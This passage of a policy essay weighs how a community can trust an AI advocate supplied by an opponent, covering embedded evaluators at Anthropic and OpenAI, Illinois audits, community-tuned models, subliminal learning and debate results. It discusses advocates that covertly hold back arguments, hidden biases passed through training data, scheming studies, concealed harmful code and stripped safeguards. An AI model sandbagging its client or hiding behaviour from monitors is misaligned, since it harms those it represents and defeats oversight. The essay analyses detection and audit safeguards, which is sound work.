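The researchers introduced random assignment, the common pool, the higher fee and the spot-checks together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Pay for accuracy came later, and reported pollution at the factories under the new rules jumped when it began. This suggests that the pay helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, because a factory can bribe even a well-paid auditor if there are no spot-checks, and auditors still gain from a reputation for leniency unless they are assigned at random.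 A challenged community that secured only neutral funding should not expect an 80 percent improvement.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the team to the examiners who work inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use Anthropic's equipment and workspace.

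Anthropic selected METR. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and holding no shares in the company they evaluate. METR raises donations for its work, and in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) it sought about $5 million for each of its main programmes. AI companies have also given METR access to their models and the usage it needs to test them.

Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Anthropic can, however, require redactions. It also works with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

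METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can remove even without a veto. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

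METR also used its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers can therefore learn what METR thinks but can't check much of the reasoning. That would be a serious weakness in an audit of an advocate. If the auditor found that the advocate's briefs ignored a certain kind of argument, the community would need to see those briefs to make the missing argument on its own.

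### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI used to keep tighter control over what evaluators published. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published results.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

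Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the terms of its work with OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment, starting in early December, of how well OpenAI's own tests detect faults such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

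The team can examine a handful of models, including their unedited written reasoning, and selected tests and records. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. The full version goes to a safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

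Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The terms also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

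That last restriction would matter a lot at an exclusion hearing. If somebody had ordered engineers to weaken the advocate, one of them might tell the auditor in conversation, but the company probably wouldn't confirm it. Employees should be able to speak to the auditor in confidence, and the auditor should be free to tell the decision-maker what they said.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if an auditor found a fault in an AI advocate just before a hearing, a delay of a few weeks could keep the finding from the decision-maker until after the ruling. Postponing the hearing would be safer than delaying the report.

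### Illinois makes the developer hire its auditor

Illinois went further than voluntary agreements when its governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. California and New York have similar laws, but only Illinois requires independent audits of large developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Starting in 2028, companies must be audited every year if they have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing power.

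The developer appoints and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor has a right to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

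Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it generally has to describe and justify what it removes. The state's attorney general is also entitled only to a redacted copy. A decision-maker with only that access would be relying on one side's judgment of what was safe to disclose.

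The ban on result-based fees closes one of the gaps in Gujarat's old system, where factories could pay for the readings they wanted. It does not remove the auditor's interest in being hired again. If a developer rehires its auditor each year with probability p, the auditor can expect this many more years of fees:

p ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose, as a hypothetical, that each year a developer has a 90 percent chance of rehiring a lenient auditor and a 40 percent chance of rehiring a strict one. The lenient auditor can expect nine more years of work, compared with about eight months for the strict one. Auditors therefore have a financial reason to be lenient even if the developer never mentions the result when it pays them.

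Even if an exclusion hearing happens only once, the side seeking exclusion could offer the auditor other work. If that side controlled the most capable AI, it might be one of the biggest customers for audits.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor can inspect | Who controls the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old rules | The factory | The factory | The factory's air and water | Auditor reports to the regulator and factory |
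| Gujarat trial | Researchers, by lot | A common pool | The same | The same, with spot-checks |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR raises donations; Anthropic provides equipment | Roughly what an employee can see | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing | Selected models, tests and records | Transluce publishes; OpenAI can seek redactions and bars results on internal models |
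| Illinois from 2028 | The developer | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary | The developer publishes a redacted copy |

An Illinois audit would probably miss a weak advocate. The law would cover an advocate fine-tuned from one of the largest models, because it counts the computing power used for the original training. But the auditor checks whether the company follows the law and its own plans for preventing catastrophes, and neither requires a model to argue equally well for every client.

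### Nominations, a draw and a common fund

The people whose case a model might argue have no say in any of these arrangements. Their community could nominate the auditor, as excluded parties in Britain nominate their special advocates, but an auditor, unlike a special advocate, is supposed to be impartial. If the community alone chose, an auditor who wanted work from similar communities would have a reason to condemn a sound AI advocate, much as Gujarat's auditors had a reason to pass dirty factories.

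Both sides could instead nominate qualified auditors to a single list, and a neutral body could draw one at random. Suppose three of the nine auditors on the list secretly favour the excluding party. If that party chose the auditor, it could appoint one of those three every time, whereas a random draw would pick one of them a third of the time. If the neutral body drew two auditors to work separately, both would favour the excluding party about 8 percent of the time (3/9 × 2/8).

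Drawing auditors at random requires enough candidates. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but few organisations can examine an advanced AI model, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law calls for a profession that does not yet exist. If every candidate relied on the side seeking exclusion for access to models, a random draw would not make the auditor independent. The neutral body might therefore have to train auditors or recruit them from universities years before any hearing.

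It would also need money that the excluding party could not withdraw. That party could pay into a common fund before anyone knew which auditor would receive the fee. The fund should cover computing as well as salaries, so that the excluding party cannot limit the tests. The fee must also cover the work. The Gujarat trial paid nearly twice the going rate because that rate was too low for a real audit. To limit the lure of later contracts, auditors could agree not to work for either side for several years. OpenAI's protocol already provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

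Spot-checks should be easier with AI than they were with factory smoke. Pollution changes from day to day, but a second auditor can run the same tests on the same version of a model. If an auditor invented ten results and the neutral body rechecked a random fifth of all results, it would have an 89 percent chance of rechecking at least one invented result (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The checks should cover failures as well as passes, because the excluding party might want a strong advocate disqualified. Spot-checks would work less well on judgements about how persuasive a brief is.

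Finally, the auditor should be required to report in full to the decision-maker by a fixed date. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but a community could hardly rely on its opponent's board to pass on bad news. The decision-maker should receive the evidence as well as the conclusions, and should decide how much of the evidence the community can see.

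### Trade secrets and endless objections

The companies have good reasons for some of their limits. Anthropic points out that information about its safety work could help malicious actors and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. A rival that learned a training method could copy it, and nobody can take back stolen weights. An auditor nominated by the community might leak secrets out of sympathy for the community.

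These are mostly reasons not to publish, and much weaker reasons to keep evidence from the decision-maker. The neutral body could vet auditors for security, give them a secure room to work in, and keep their notes there under its control. A ban on taking notes would be too strict, because an auditor comparing hundreds of briefs cannot remember all the results. If the excluding party still refused to show how it had trained the advocate, the decision-maker should treat the audit as failed. The party could then keep its training methods secret, but it could not use that advocate to meet its duty to give the community a hearing.

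The community could abuse the process too. If it keeps its share of the future until a ruling, it gains from delay and could reject one auditor after another. A limit on unexplained objections would prevent this. With nine names on the list, each side could strike out two, which would leave at least five for the draw. Either side could make unlimited further objections if it gave reasons, such as an auditor's past work for its opponent, and the neutral body would rule on them within a few days.

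A community that objects to every auditor may still be right, particularly if all the auditors depend on its opponent for their income. The neutral body should then look for auditors elsewhere, even abroad, before going ahead. If it found a qualified auditor with no such ties and the community still refused to cooperate, the audit could proceed without the community's help. The auditor would have to tell the decision-maker which tests could not be run as a result, such as those that needed the community's own examples of a good brief.

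## A challenged community's own model

A community that trusts neither the supplied advocate nor anyone available to audit it could bring its own model. It would then train and choose the advocate itself and keep the advocate's files on its own machines. The main drawback is that its model will probably be weaker than the excluding party's.

### Agents that answer to their users

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue that people should control the AI agents that act for them in online shopping, search and social media. They expect the companies that dominate the internet to supply most agents, because those companies already have the users, the data and billions invested in models. Such a "platform agent" could record everything its user does and steer purchases towards the company's own products. Users would also find it hard to switch, since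 a new agent would know nothing about them.

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish a representative, who acts for one side as a lawyer should, from a go-between, who deals with both. An advocate supplied by the side seeking exclusion is called a representative, but its owner is the community's opponent. Kapoor and colleagues want "agent advocates" that serve only the user. They call on governments to give the public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms do not own. They want developers to adopt open standards, so that agents from different makers can communicate and carry credentials showing who is responsible for them. They also want regulators to stop platforms from shutting out rival agents, for example by blocking them from websites.

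All three would help a challenged community. It could afford to run a good model, exchange documents with the decision-maker through its own software, and keep working even if a large company wanted to cut it off. But Kapoor and colleagues rely on liberal democracies to provide the computing and enforce the rules. If the government is the party seeking exclusion, it also controls the public computers. The community would need to get its access from a body that the coalition couldn't direct, preferably before the dispute began.

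They also concede that nobody knows how to make an agent reliably loyal. A community that runs its own model removes an outside controller, but the model may still misunderstand or ignore what the community wants.

### Renting, tuning and downloading

A community could rent a model from one of the excluding party's rivals, pay a company to fine-tune one, or download an open-weight model and tune it on its own hardware.

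| Route | What the excluding party could see | What it could block | What it could shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting a rival's model | Drafts, if it can obtain the rival's records | Access, by putting pressure on the rival | Little directly |
| Fine-tuning through a company's service | Drafts and training examples, if it owns the service or can obtain its records | The tuning job and later access | The tuning method and the original model, if it owns the service |
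| Tuning an open-weight model privately | Nothing, if the machines are secure | Chips, hosting and future releases, but not a copy already downloaded | The original training, if it made the model, and any training examples its models wrote |

Renting a model is the easiest option, and the community can drop one that does badly. But the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains that the developer of a closed model can monitor its use and withdraw it. Kapoor and colleagues think small companies could build agent advocates on rented models, but consider this too fragile because a developer can change its strategy. If the community rents from a rival developer, the coalition that owns the best AI might be that developer's customer, investor or regulator.

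With a fine-tuning service, the community uploads examples and the company gives it access to an altered model, usually without handing over the weights. The company could reject the examples, and quite likely would if they came from a creed that most people find abhorrent. It may also not explain how it tunes the model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on open-weight models because OpenAI does not give details of how its service tunes models. The paper's results suggest that those details can matter a great deal.

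Nobody can recall a downloaded model, and repeating the search of Rachel Toney's safe would require getting into the community's building, but the community still depends on what developers choose to publish. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai, a Chinese company, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work. Kapoor and colleagues expect American platforms to use their licences to forbid agents that take revenue from them. Chinese developers have to follow state censorship rules, though others have so far been able to get round the effects.

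Hardware is another limit. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. A community that wanted a more current model would need much more hardware. If it rented that hardware, it would again depend on a supplier who could cut it off.

### Models from Dharamshala, Gab and a chat group

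Tibetan exiles in Dharamshala, India, have a model called Monlam Melong. Geshe Lobsang Monlam, a Tibetan monk and programmer, built it with a small team, and it draws on material equivalent to about 140,000 books on Tibetan history, literature and grammar. In the developers' own tests, it scored 73 percent on about 1,500 questions in those subjects and 71 percent on an Indian school exam in Tibetan, according to Chokyi (2025), in *At 2025 Monlam Manifest, Centre Declares Melong Outperforms Global AI in Tibetan*. The developers say it beat Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. A version that reasons for about 30 seconds came first and the standard version came third, so another model came second.

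Monlam Melong also handles more than 140 languages, which it is very unlikely to have learned from Tibetan books. The team probably started from a larger developer's model, in which case Monlam Melong inherited whatever that developer had trained into it.

In March 2026 a company in Lhasa launched a rival called DeepZang. Nyidon reports in *China's 'first Tibetan AI' claim contested as Dharamshala's Monlam AI predates DeepZang* that the company's chairman said it would give users a credible source on Tibetan culture, history and politics and curb "distorted" narratives. The Chinese government has approved it for public use, according to StratNews Global's *In Tibetan LLMs, It's Dharmshala's Monlam Vs China's DeepZang*. Tibetans can therefore choose between a model from their own exile community and one approved by the government that many of those exiles fled. This is probably the closest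 real parallel to choosing between one's own advocate and a supplied one. The exile model is reportedly strong in Tibetan, which the big developers have had little reason to master, but good exam answers don't show that it could argue a long case.

Gab, an American social network popular with the far right, has its own model, Arya. Mainstream developers train their models to avoid much of what Gab's users post. The Blue Square Alliance, which campaigns against antisemitism, reports that Arya has often produced antisemitic content and misinformation, and that there is no public information about how Gab trained or tuned it. Gab's chief executive says Arya consistently tests as right-wing.

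In June 2026 the Washington Post asked several models political questions, limited them to 30 words, and had a reporter score which side's arguments they gave. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives these results:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Only right-leaning arguments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
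| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. A conservative would therefore have found a right-leaning argument in half of Arya's answers and nearly all of Gemini's. The test didn't assign the models a side, so Arya might do better as an assigned advocate. Still, a community can't assume that a model marketed to it will produce its arguments.

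Tuning a model now takes few enough resources that a much smaller group can do it. IrregularChat, an online community, fine-tuned Google's open-weight Gemma 4 on 4,178 examples from its wiki, question-and-answer pages and news summaries. It trained 267 million of the model's 31.5 billion parameters, or 0.85 percent.

### What cheap tuning leaves in place

IrregularChat used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. A model stores many of its weights in large tables. Suppose one table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Instead of changing each number independently, LoRA trains two thin tables, one 4,096 by r and the other r by 4,096, and adds their product to the original, where r is called the rank. At rank 8, the two thin tables contain 65,536 numbers, 0.4 percent as many as the original.

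Training an add-on is often enough to teach a model a community's vocabulary and the style of a brief. The add-on can counteract a fault in the original weights but can't remove it. A little training counteracted faults very well in Cedar and Oak, though Oak needed an example of the task it was failing. A community that tuned a model on its scriptures might therefore leave a fault in legal argument uncorrected.

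### Cats, owls and lists of numbers

A small community may not have thousands of good examples, and it will be tempted to get a stronger model to write them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described a risk of doing this, which they called subliminal learning. As Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then train a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists. The student often starts naming the owl as its favourite animal, although it has never seen the instruction or the word.

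Researchers disagree about why. One theory is that making a model more likely to produce "owl" also makes it more likely to produce certain unrelated numbers, so training on those numbers makes it more likely to produce "owl".

An excluding party's model might pass on a reluctance to argue for the community in the same way. The training examples would look innocent, so reading them would not reveal it. Feng and colleagues also studied a variant in which the teacher writes nothing and only helps select pairs of existing answers, one better and one worse. The student still picks up the bias. A community that wrote all its own texts but used its opponent's model to choose the best ones might not be safe either.

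Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that the effect is fragile. In their tests it peaked at an intermediate LoRA rank and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the model's opening instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 percent of answers when those instructions matched the ones used in training, but in only 20 percent when they named a different company's chatbot. The untrained model mentioned them in 9 percent.

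In November, Feng and colleagues disputed part of this. They adjusted the training step size separately for each rank and found that the effect was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher biased towards cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named cats as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student whose weights had all been retrained. More examples strengthened the effect. Full retraining could also transmit the bias, but needed far more data.

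Both teams found the effect mainly with LoRA, the method a community with little money would use. The community can reduce the risk by choosing a base model from a different family, because subliminal learning is strongest when the teacher and student models started as the same model. It can also write and select its own examples. Feng and colleagues recommend testing for a bias with everyday requests as well as direct questions, because many students gave "Qwen", their own name, as their favourite animal but put the teacher's animal into their stories.

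A habit of leaving out one client's best argument may not pass between models as easily as a liking for cats, which is a simpler trait.

### Months behind the frontier

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In May, Epoch AI estimated the overall gap at four months on average, a difference in ability it compares to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, it put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

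The gap is larger on tests that developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. An exclusion hearing would be more like a private test, because the case would be new. The side seeking exclusion could also use its own unreleased models, which these comparisons leave out.

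None of these figures says how often the weaker model would lose an argument. Chess players use Elo ratings for this, and AI researchers have borrowed them. If two debaters have ratings A and B, the chance that the first wins is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A) ÷ 400))

The expected win rate depends only on the difference between the two ratings, and it is 50 percent when they are equal. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, o3's win rates against Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini correspond to leads of about 78, 139 and 241 points, so a gap of 100 points between two good models is realistic.

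### When one side has the better model

Judges usually notice when one debater's model is weaker. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), four models of unequal strength debated in seven tournaments, each with a different AI judge. All but the weakest judge ranked the debaters in the same order, from Mistral Large down to the much smaller Mistral 7B. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) found that debaters who answered visual questions more accurately also won more debates.

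*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that stronger models tended to score higher, but that arguing for the truth was often easier. A community with a good case might therefore lose less from a weak advocate than the ratings suggest. But the paper's debates were about questions with correct answers, which disputes about values may not have.

Ratings from AI judges may also be a poor guide to how well a model will do with a human judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), AI judges rated one of the weaker debaters 139 points above another, but the two had very similar results with human judges. Both did noticeably worse than the strongest model.

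In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied a different mismatch, between the debaters and a weaker judge. On their main set of questions, more capable judges were right more often, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. With a judge 400 points below the debaters, their fitted curves gave a success rate of 51.7 percent, barely better than chance. This suggests that a decision-maker much less able than both advocates would gain little even from an evenly matched debate, though the study didn't measure what happens when one advocate is much stronger than the other.

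People may not realise that they have the weaker advocate. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of its employees. In two of the four parallel markets, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or the smaller, weaker Haiku 4.5. When both models sold the same item, Opus got $3.64 more on average, in markets where the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku got $38 for it.

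Yet participants rated the deals equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. The stakes were low and the participants were volunteers from one company. Even so, a community that brings a weaker model should not count on noticing what it loses, or on recovering it by telling the model to bargain aggressively.

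### When a weaker advocate is the better choice

Suppose the case is evenly balanced and the excluding party offers an advocate as capable as its own. If the advocate is honest, the community wins 50 percent of the time. If it holds back, assume that the community wins 20 percent. The community's own model is 100 points weaker, so it wins 36 percent of the time. If q is the chance that the supplied advocate is holding back, its expected win rate is:

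0.5 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q = 0.5 − 0.3q

This falls below 0.36 when q is more than about 47 percent. The answer depends heavily on the capability gap:

| How much weaker the own model is | How often it wins | It is the better choice if the chance of holding back exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 43% | 24% |
| 100 points | 36% | 47% |
| 200 points | 24% | 87% |

Above about 241 points, the community's own model wins less than 20 percent of the time, and the community would do better with an advocate that was certain to hold back.

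The threshold also depends on how badly the supplied advocate would perform. For a 100-point gap, it would fall from 47 to 31 percent if the advocate could cut the community's chances to 5 percent, and rise to 93 percent if it could cut them only to 35 percent. An advocate that quietly leaves out the decisive argument is closer to the first case.

An audit can change the decision. Suppose the community initially sees a 50 percent chance of sabotage, and the audit catches 60 percent of sabotaged models and never flags one that isn't sabotaged. If the supplied advocate passes, the chance that it is sabotaged drops to about 29 percent. The community should then switch from its own model to the supplied one if the gap between them is 100 points, but not if it is 50.

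The community may also narrow the gap by tuning its model to hold the community's views, since the models in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* did better when they defended their own beliefs.

### If the community is dangerous

The excluding party might reply that the community is dangerous and should not have a powerful model of its own. This isn't always an excuse, because a group that wants to torment people, or that makes threats to extract resources, could use the model for much more than writing a brief. People can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and the Combating Terrorism Center found almost none left on models altered to remove them. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

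Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that agent advocates may embolden malicious users, and suggest using defensive agents to detect and intercept them. Detecting and intercepting them would be hard if the community ran its model on private machines, because the privacy that protects its drafts would also hide an attack.

But a community can download an open-weight model whether or not it gets a hearing. Forbidding it to use that model as an advocate would weaken its defence without reducing its ability to do harm. The objection applies mainly to anything extra the hearing would provide, such as more computing power or a stronger model.

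A neutral body could provide those extras with limits. The advocate needs to read, reason and write, but it doesn't need hacking tools or detailed knowledge of how to grow a virus. The neutral body could run it on machines without general internet access and test whether tuning had weakened its safeguards. If automatic filters flagged a dangerous request, a security-cleared reviewer could read it without seeing the rest of the community's drafts. The excluding party should not run the filters, because it could label the community's strongest arguments as dangerous.

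Some tuning would have to be allowed, or the model might refuse to defend the creed at all. The test should measure only whether the model will help someone carry out an attack, not whether it will argue that a hated practice should be legal.

### Using the own model as a check

The community could also accept the supplied advocate and use its own model to check the advocate's work. Suppose it switches to its own model, still 100 points weaker, whenever the check flags the advocate. Assume the check has a 50% chance of flagging an advocate that is holding back and a 20% chance of wrongly flagging an honest one.

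| Chance that the supplied advocate holds back | Supplied advocate alone | Own model alone | Supplied advocate with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 36% | 45% |
| 40% | 38% | 36% | 40% |
| 70% | 29% | 36% | 34% |

On these assumptions, the check is the best option when the chance of holding back is between about 26 and 58 percent. Below that range, false alarms do more harm than the check prevents, and above it the community should rely on its own model from the start.

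It is unclear whether a weaker model could check that well. Carro and colleagues found that weak AI judges mostly failed to correct their mistakes after reading a debate, whereas *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion. Engels and colleagues also tested whether models could spot harmful code that another model had hidden in a program. Stronger models more often produced hidden code that worked, but their working code was no harder to spot than that of weaker models. The researchers note that the hidden code in their test was simpler than real examples.

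The community's own model would have an easier task if it only had to list arguments, rather than decide whether the supplied advocate was cheating. It could write its list before seeing the advocate's brief, so that a polished draft would not influence it. Members of the community would then compare the two. The supplied advocate would have to include each missing argument or explain in writing why it was too weak to use, and the community could overrule it. A false alarm would then mean writing an extra paragraph rather than losing the stronger advocate. The community's model might miss an argument that only a more capable model could find, but if it had learned from the community's own thinkers, it should at least be able to list the arguments they have already made.
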